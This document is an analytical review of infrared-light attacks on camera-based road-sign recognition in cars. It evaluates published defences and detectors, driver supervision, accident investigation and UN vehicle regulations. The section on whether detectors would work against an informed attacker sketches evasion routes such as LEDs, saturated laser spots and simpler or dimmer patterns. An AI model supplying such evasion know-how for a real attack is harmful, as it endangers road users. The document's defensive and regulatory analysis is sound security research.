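| Images | Correct, no defence | Correct, small mask | Correct, large mask | Wrongly certified, small mask | Wrongly certified, large mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95 | 82 | 66 | 13 | 29 |
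| Attacked | 29 | 4 | 4 | 54 | 71 |

The paper's figure of at least 33.5 per cent for PatchCleanser's wrong certifications is the average of the 13 and 54 per cent for the small mask. That mask could not cover the whole disc, so part of the test broke the method's own assumption. With the large mask, which could cover it, the average rose to 50 per cent. These averages weight clean and attacked images equally, so they are a poor guide to ordinary driving, where almost every sign is clean and the drop from 95 per cent correct to 82 or 66 would matter most. The samples are also small, and the clean percentages are all consistent with sets of only 14 images.

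In one case the defence itself caused the error. Without the defence, one classifier read the stop sign correctly every time because the disc was too small to fool it. With PatchCleanser and the small mask, the classifier never read the sign correctly, and 90 per cent of the results were wrongly certified.

Zimmer and colleagues did not test PatchCleanser, but their pattern covers the whole sign, so any mask that removed it would leave nothing to read. They tested two other defences in simulated near-darkness, where their attack succeeded in 95 per cent of cases. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, reduced this to 63 per cent. Smoothing, which replaces each pixel with a typical value from its surroundings, reduced it to between 62 and 68 per cent. Smoothing can erase an isolated dark square two pixels wide, but the attack used up to 192 of 256 squares, and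 when squares join into larger shapes, most of each shape remains.

### Four ways to detect infrared light

Each of the four infrared studies proposes software that looks for a physical trace of its own attack. The table shows the percentage of images on which three of these detectors raised an alarm. Wang and colleagues summarise the fourth detector's results differently.

| Cue and test conditions | Alarms on attacked images | Alarms on clean images |
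|---|---|---|
| Laser grain (2024), day | 96 | 2.7 |
| Laser grain (2024), night | 92 | 6.7 |
| Number of shapes (2025), stationary | 98 | 0 |
| Number of shapes (2025), moving car | 75 | 3.4 |
| Colour imbalance (2026) | 55–99 | 0.007 |

The 2021 detector by Wang and colleagues finds reddish light sources in the picture and checks each for a matching glow on the road. If there is none, it treats the source as infrared. A real red light colours the road surface, but they say the road absorbs most infrared.

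The team measured performance as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine light. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. The steps for finding lights and excluding unsuitable surfaces each scored 0.99, but the complete detector scored only 0.82, partly because other lights at night interfered with the reflections.

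The physical claim behind this cue is also too broad. In the team's 2021 demonstration, a camera with a phone sensor detected visible magenta light reflected from a white wall and a green one, but no reflected infrared. But the three later studies all recorded infrared reflected from road signs, and Kühr and colleagues noticed that infrared reflections brightened the whole picture when their camera had no filter. A weak filter in the 2021 camera could explain why it missed the reflection.

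This detector cannot protect road signs because it looks for lamps, and a sign under this kind of attack only reflects light. The software also excludes road signs from the surfaces it examines because they are too smooth.

Sato and colleagues detect infrared laser light on a sign by the grain in its reflection. Their software first selects the areas of the sign that show the false colours their camera gives to infrared, which ranged from purple in dim light to orange in bright light. It then blurs a copy of the picture and compares it with the original. If a grainy row of pixels has the values 180, 60, 180 and 60, blurring changes them all to about 120, a difference of about 60 at each pixel. Smooth paint with a value of 120 hardly changes. The software raises an alarm if more than 1 per cent of the area shows such fine variation.

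The paper's headline result of 96 per cent detection with 6.7 per cent false alarms combines the better detection rate, from daytime, with the worse false-alarm rate, from night. Each test used only 75 attacked and 75 clean images, so 6.7 per cent is five false alarms, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 15 per cent. The images also came from the same camera and test drives that supplied the colour ranges, so the result is probably too optimistic.

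Zimmer and colleagues detect attacks by counting the regions in a sign. An ordinary sign has only a few, such as a border, a background and some digits, while their grid of shadows breaks it into many more. They used Segment Anything, a large neural network that divides pictures into regions, and treated a sign as attacked if the number of regions exceeded a threshold. The best threshold was 22 with a stationary camera and 9 in images from a moving car, where signs are often small and the network finds fewer regions. A production car would therefore need a threshold that changes with distance.

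The team chose each threshold using the same images it used to report results, so results on new images would probably be worse. The stationary test had only 54 clean images, too few to show that false alarms are rare. The team says its detector performs far better than smoothing or adversarial training, but it tested the detector on photographs from the drives and the other two defences on simulated near-darkness, which is harder.

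Kühr and colleagues' software checks the edges of very bright areas. In the middle of their infrared disc, all three colour channels reach the maximum and the picture is white. Just outside, red and blue are still close to the maximum while green has already fallen, which leaves a magenta fringe. The software finds each white area and counts how many pixels in a box around it fall within the top five brightness levels in each channel. If red and blue both have more such pixels than green, it raises an alarm.

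The detection rate ranged from 55 per cent for the 20 cm disc to 99 per cent for the stop sign at night. The researchers say detection declines for smaller displays, but this doesn't fit their figures, since the 10 cm disc scored 66 per cent and the portable 15 cm one 98, both higher than the 20 cm disc.

Two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images is by far the best result of its kind here. But the clean images are frames from a small number of videos, showing the same two signs with the display switched off. They probably include few of the things that might cause false alarms on a real street, such as a pink neon sign or a low sun behind purple cloud. The rule is also specific to one sensor. If a camera recorded infrared as plain red, its images would have no excess of blue, and the software would miss the attack.

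### Would the detectors work against someone who knows them?

None of the four teams tested this. Sato and colleagues dismiss detectors of this general type because attackers can usually adapt to them. They still propose one, but did not try to evade it.

Their own results suggest a weakness in the detector, because a laser spot that saturates the camera loses much of its grain. An attacker could also use LEDs, whose light has no strong grain. Zimmer and colleagues make this point about their own lamp, but they could not test the earlier detector on their images because its code was not public.

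Counting shapes would probably not expose a laser spot or a spinning disc, because each adds only one or two shapes. The grid of shadows can also be made simpler. In simulation at 2,000 lux, 32 dark squares were enough to cause some wrong label in about 90 per cent of cases, and a search could also favour squares that join together, leaving fewer shapes to count. The colour-imbalance detector starts from a saturated area, so a dimmer pattern might escape it, though the attack would be less effective. A car could run several detectors together, but their false alarms would add up.

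A car could also check whether a sign keeps the same label from one frame to the next, as a real sign should. Zimmer and colleagues argue that this would not expose their best targeted attack, which produced the chosen label in almost every frame. The check might work better against the spinning display, because some networks' readings of it changed with distance, but the change may come too late for the car to react.

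### What if attacks are very rare?

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector. If p is the share of signs under attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Nobody knows p, but suppose it is one in 100,000, which may well be too high. The laser detector's headline figures are a 96 per cent detection rate and a 6.7 per cent false-alarm rate. Out of 10 million signs, 100 would be under attack, and the detector would raise an alarm for 96 of them and for about 670,000 clean signs. Only about one alarm in 7,000 would be real. A driver who passes 40 signs a day would get nearly three false alarms a day and would meet an attacked sign about once in seven years.

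The best score in these studies also looks different at this rate. Zimmer and colleagues report an F1 score of up to 99 per cent for counting shapes. The score combines P, the share of alarms that are real, with R, the share of attacks that raise an alarm:

F1 = 2·P·R / (P + R)

In the stationary test, 400 of the 454 images contained an attack, so most alarms would have been correct even if raised at random. In the moving-car test, the F1 score was 85 per cent, and attacked images again outnumbered clean ones. If only one sign in 100,000 were attacked, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give an F1 score of about 0.04 per cent.

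If Kühr and colleagues' false-alarm rate held on public roads, between 7 and 12 per cent of alarms would be real. For half of alarms to be real, a detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000. Showing that a detector is that good would take several hundred thousand clean images of different signs.

If three frames gave independent results, waiting for three alarms in a row would cut the laser detector's false-alarm rate from 6.7 to 0.03 per cent, and almost 3 per cent of alarms would be real. The actual improvement would be smaller, because a sign with a purple sticker or a rough, rusty surface may cause a false alarm in every frame. Cars could share a list of signs that often cause alarms and give more weight to an alarm at a sign that had never caused one. But an attack already in place when the first cars pass would end up on the list.

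### What should the car do after an alarm?

Only Wang and colleagues specify a response, which is to alert the driver. They consider their detector accurate enough for this but don't estimate how many alerts would be false.

A response is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

q · B > (1 − q) · C

Here q is the chance that the alarm is real, B is the harm the response prevents in a real attack, and C is the harm it does after a false alarm. In the laser detector example, q is 0.00014, so B must be about 7,000 times C. Hard braking fails this test by a wide margin. At a false-alarm rate of 6.7 per cent, the car would brake hard for about one clean sign in 15, and the cars behind it might not stop in time.

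When a car doubts its reading of a sign, it could take a few more pictures, read the sign again with a filtered camera, or check a map if it has one. None of these disturbs other traffic, so even thousands of false alarms would do little harm. If the doubt remains, the car could choose the more cautious of the plausible readings, for example by easing off the accelerator when it cannot tell a 50 from an 80. But if the label is "speed limit" and the outline has eight sides, the car should prepare to stop, because few signs other than stop signs have that shape.

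The car's response to an alarm also has to be mild because an attacker can trigger the detector on purpose. If an alarm made the car brake, the attacker could use any infrared light that set off the detector and would no longer need a pattern that fools the classifier.

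## What happens to human supervision when the driver cannot see the cause?

If neither a filter nor a detector stops an infrared pattern, the driver is the last safeguard in a car with driver assistance. Drivers can't see the pattern, but they can see the real sign and notice what the car does, so they can still catch the error, though sometimes too late to prevent harm.

### The argument that supervision fails

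Both Wang and colleagues and Sato and colleagues present infrared light as a way to get past the human supervisor. Their reasoning comes down to three premises:

1. Driver assistance relies on a person to catch its errors.
2. People can anticipate an error only from what they perceive.
3. An infrared pattern gives them nothing to perceive.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), written in a forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. It acknowledges that these systems may not comply with every traffic rule in every country, and explicitly relies on the driver's involvement to compensate.

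Wang and colleagues call this reliance the "human eyes defense strategy". They argue that infrared light defeats it, because the driver learns of the attack only after the car has done something harmful. They add that a driver who sees a fake sign might report it to the police, which could expose the attacker.

The claim about anticipation is the weakest. Drivers can also anticipate errors from experience, for example if the car often misreads signs at dusk. And a driver who sees a sticker on a stop sign can't tell whether it will fool the car. In the tests of printed stickers on production cars, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect, so a driver who took over at every sticker would usually have done so needlessly. Drivers have a better chance of anticipating an error when the attack is visible, but the advantage is smaller than the infrared studies suggest.

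Infrared gives drivers no warning apart from the faint glow of some lamps and any equipment left in view. But a driver can still react when the car fails to slow down for a stop sign, even without knowing why, so Sato and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that people cannot react to an attack they cannot perceive.

### How independent is the driver's check?

Infrared light can fool the camera without affecting the driver's view, so the two can check each other. Suppose an infrared pattern makes the car miss a stop sign on half of all approaches, and the driver fails to correct the car one time in 50. If those failures are independent, the car runs the sign on one approach in 100.

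But how often the driver misses an error depends partly on how well the car has driven so far. The introduction to Regulation 171 warns that the better a system works, the more drivers trust it and the less closely they supervise it. If years of faultless driving by the car led the driver to miss one error in five, the car in this example would run the sign on one approach in ten.

The regulation requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The table shows the latest time the car can take each step if the driver keeps looking away, and how far it travels by then at 50 km/h. Manufacturers can make their cars respond sooner.

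| Step | Seconds since the driver looked away | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to look at the road | 5 | 69 m |
| Stronger warning | 8 | 111 m |
| Instruction to take control | 13 | 181 m |
| Car begins to bring itself to a stop | 18 | 250 m |

A driver could therefore look away for the whole approach to a stop sign without a warning. Looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds can count as paying attention again, although manufacturers must also guard against repeated short glances away. The drafters acknowledge that these systems cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

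The car must always display the speed limit it has determined, so the driver can compare it with the sign. The regulation doesn't explicitly require the same for stop signs. Unless the manufacturer chooses to display the stop signs the car detects, the driver may not learn that the car has missed one until it doesn't brake.

These details come from the original version of the regulation, and the United Nations (2025) has since notified countries of amendments. A further proposal from April 2026 would let systems operate without asking drivers to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. This change would matter more for errors that drivers must correct by steering than for a missed stop sign, which they correct by braking.

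### How late can the driver act?

As an illustration, take a car approaching a stop sign at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. It covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs

13.9 × 1 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres

to stop. A driver who brakes for the sign as usual, without waiting for the car, has plenty of room. The difficulty arises when the driver expects the car to brake and waits to see whether it does.

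If the car normally brakes for stop signs at a comfortable 3 m/s², it would begin about 32 metres before the line. Until then, a car that has missed the sign behaves like one that has detected it. The driver then has about 4.5 metres, or 0.3 seconds, to notice that the car isn't braking. If noticing takes half a second, the car crosses the line at about 21 km/h, and if it takes a full second, at about 41 km/h.

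The time available to notice the error, w, is

w = (v / 2) · (1 / a_c − 1 / a_d) − t

where v is the speed, a_c is the car's normal braking, a_d is the driver's emergency braking and t is the driver's reaction time. If the car normally brakes at a gentler 2 m/s², w rises from 0.3 to 1.5 seconds, because the car starts to brake earlier and its failure to do so is apparent sooner. But if the car brakes at 3 m/s² and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, w is negative. Even a driver who notices the error at once cannot then stop at the line.

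The one-second reaction time is an assumption. None of the four infrared studies measured how quickly a supervising driver would notice and correct an error like this, so the claim that drivers would respond too late remains a prediction.

### Braking for nothing

Drivers notice sudden braking much sooner than a failure to brake, because they can feel the car slow down. Under Regulation 171, they can override the braking by pressing the accelerator. But if the car brakes at 5 m/s² for a phantom red light and the driver takes one second to respond, the car has already slowed from 50 to 32 km/h.

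The car behind is in greater danger. If both cars brake equally hard to a stop, the gap between them must be at least the distance the second car travels before its driver reacts, which is 14 metres for a one-second reaction. A car following half a second behind has a gap of only 7 metres and would hit the first.

Not seeing the cause also makes it harder for the driver to decide what to do. A driver who sees the car miss a stop sign knows to brake, but when the car brakes suddenly for no visible reason, the driver may wonder whether it has detected a child they overlooked. Hesitating before overriding the brakes is reasonable, but the car keeps slowing in the meantime.

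A false speed limit usually leaves the driver more time to react. If the car reads a limit lower than its current maximum speed, Regulation 171 requires it to adopt the lower limit automatically, unless the driver has already set a speed below both the old and new limits. The car must also signal the change with a sound or vibration, though drivers can turn this signal off permanently. If the false limit is higher, the car speeds up gradually. Accelerating at 1 m/s², it goes from 50 km/h to only about 61 km/h in three seconds, and a driver who notices can brake.

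### What changes when nobody is supervising?

In automated driving, nobody is required to check the car's behaviour against the real sign. Some automated systems can request that a person take over, but a system that assigns high confidence to a wrong label would have no trigger for that request. A passenger might notice that the car has ignored a stop sign but may not have a brake pedal to stop it.

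A remote operator, if there is one, might notice what a driver cannot see. Sato and colleagues note that people might be able to see infrared reflections through the car's own camera, so an operator watching its live video might notice a purple patch on the sign or a magenta light where there should be nothing. This would help most when a car has stopped for a phantom red light and stays there, because the operator has time to look, but it would help little with a missed stop sign, which the car passes within seconds.

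On 24 June 2026, the UNECE forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer must show that it poses no unreasonable risk. A competent driver would stop at a stop sign with an infrared pattern on it, because the sign looks normal to people, so a car that drove through would fall short of that standard. But if authorities judge performance over all driving, a few attacks would hardly affect the result. The reported requirements don't specify which comparison applies.

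News reports also disagree on when the rules take effect. WAM expected this in about a month, while a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* gave January 2027. The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements with different members, which may explain the two dates.

### Could investigators find the cause afterwards?

Sato and colleagues point out that an infrared attack is hard to tell apart from an ordinary malfunction. Once the infrared light is off, investigators would reasonably suspect the software first, since ordinary misreadings are presumably far more common than attacks.

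The best evidence would be the original images from the camera that misread the sign, together with the labels the software assigned and the time of each. A dashcam or phone with an infrared-cut filter would record a normal sign, which could mislead investigators into thinking the car simply made a mistake. Comparing that recording with the original images would reveal the infrared patch. Heavy video compression could remove some of this evidence, especially the fine grain of laser light.

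Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance systems, requires manufacturers to notify the approval authority when they learn of a collision that sets off an airbag or causes an injury that needs medical attention. This applies if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. The first notice may contain only basic facts, such as the time, place and type of accident. The manufacturer must then investigate whether the system was involved, but the reporting rules do not require the car to store camera images.

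The required annual report covers such collisions and occasions when the system switched itself off, among other things, but it need not include cases in which the driver overrode the system. If an infrared pattern made 100 cars miss a stop sign and every driver braked in time, the required figures might show nothing unusual. Yet a cluster of overrides at one sign would be a useful clue, particularly if all the cars had the same type of camera.

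Automated vehicles should leave better records. WAM reports that they must have a system that stores safety-relevant data and keeps it available for oversight. An April 2026 correction to the draft rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), required vehicles to record images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a May proposal with the same period. The requirement may have changed since, because late amendments altered the data-recording provisions of the companion UN Regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

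A seven-second recording would normally be long enough to show a missed stop sign, since a car at 50 km/h covers 97 metres in that time. It might be too short to show a false speed limit. A car at 100 km/h covers 194 metres in seven seconds, so if it had misread a sign a kilometre before a crash, the recording would start long after the mistake. The car would need to keep at least one image of every sign whose label still affected its driving.

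CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) reports the car-parts industry's concern that excessive data requirements would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design. That is a fair objection to keeping all video indefinitely, but a weaker one to keeping short clips, since 14 seconds of video from one camera takes up about 18 megabytes at an assumed 10 megabits per second.

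Investigators also need access to the recordings. UN guidance from 2025 recommends that manufacturers promptly give authorised bodies all stored data in a standard, machine-readable format, according to IGARR's *United Nations new regulation for emergency lane keeping system* (2025).

Without images, a driver who ran a stop sign in plain view would struggle to show that someone had fooled the car. Regulation 171 leaves the driver responsible for controlling the car, but it governs vehicle approval and does not set duties for drivers. National law determines who is liable after a crash.

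### Do the cybersecurity rules cover light on a sign?

The main UN cybersecurity rules probably cover infrared patterns on road signs, though no provision mentions infrared light or altered signs. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A manufacturer could argue that a pattern on a sign does not threaten any component, because the camera records the light as designed.

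The list of threats in the regulation's annex weakens that argument, because it includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect. Its example is a magnet placed near a sensor that measures magnetic fields. The magnet changes the reading without altering the electronics, much as infrared light does with a camera. The comparison is imperfect because the annex lists the magnet under physical manipulation of vehicle systems, while an infrared pattern can be on a sign several metres away.

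Manufacturers also have to assess "any other relevant risk", including risks the annex doesn't list. Since researchers have published infrared attacks, a manufacturer with an unfiltered sign-reading camera would find it hard to justify leaving these attacks out of its assessment, though this is an inference from the text. The regulation does not require an infrared-cut filter, and a manufacturer could conclude that the risk is too low to need one.

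The countermeasures that the annex lists for these threats would not stop light reflected from a road sign. For interference with sensors, it calls for security controls on systems with remote access, and for physical manipulation, it calls for measures against unauthorised access. For a different threat, the falsification of driving data, the annex more usefully recommends comparing data from different sources. If the listed measures are unsuitable, the manufacturer has to find another appropriate one.

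The list should therefore not be read literally. A 2022 workshop for national regulators concluded that the annex should not become a checklist, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* records that a supplement that took effect in January 2024 clarified the regulation's examples of spoofing, but those examples still concern messages such as radio and satellite signals.

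Approval authorities have to test whether a manufacturer's security measures work, focusing on the risks the manufacturer has rated as high. If it rates infrared as a low risk, the authority may never test for it. Vehicles must also provide data for analysing attempted or successful cyberattacks. The regulation does not specifically require camera images, so a manufacturer that ignored attacks on signs might not store the evidence needed to recognise one.

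### Is it a cyberattack or a perception error?

For driver assistance, Regulation 171 requires the safety assessment to cover both cyberattacks that affect safety and cases where a system without a fault misunderstands its surroundings. An infrared pattern fits at least one of these descriptions, and arguably both, so it matters less which one applies. Manufacturers must also maintain effective communication between their safety and cybersecurity departments, which should make it harder for either to leave the problem to the other.

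Two engineering standards reflect the same division. ISO/SAE 21434 covers vehicle cybersecurity, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as those caused by a sensor's limitations. Regulation 155 mentions both in a footnote as examples of what approval authorities' staff should know, but makes neither compulsory. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, goes a little further in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, stating that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely to those of ISO 21434. A manufacturer that follows ISO 21434 may therefore find approval easier, but this does not settle how it should treat infrared light.

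Even where the rules apply, a system that misreads a sign doesn't automatically break them. Regulation 171 only requires a system to "aim to" determine the speed limit, which allows for failures caused by outside disturbances. During manoeuvres such as turns, the system must be "designed to" respond to stop signs, and authorities check this partly by examining the design. If a system fails either requirement during assessment, the manufacturer must explain why and show that the system still poses no unreasonable risk.

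The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar situations. Infrared light on a sign does not mislead a human driver, so any crash it causes through the car's software adds a risk that manual driving does not have. But the definition refers to the overall level of risk, which also depends on the crashes the system prevents. A manufacturer could therefore argue that its system is safe enough without specific protection against infrared.

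The European Union also requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the speed limit the car has determined. Cars commonly get that limit at least partly by reading signs with a camera, so an infrared pattern could cause a false warning or prevent a genuine one. The driver can override the system, which makes such an error less dangerous than one in a car that sets its own speed.
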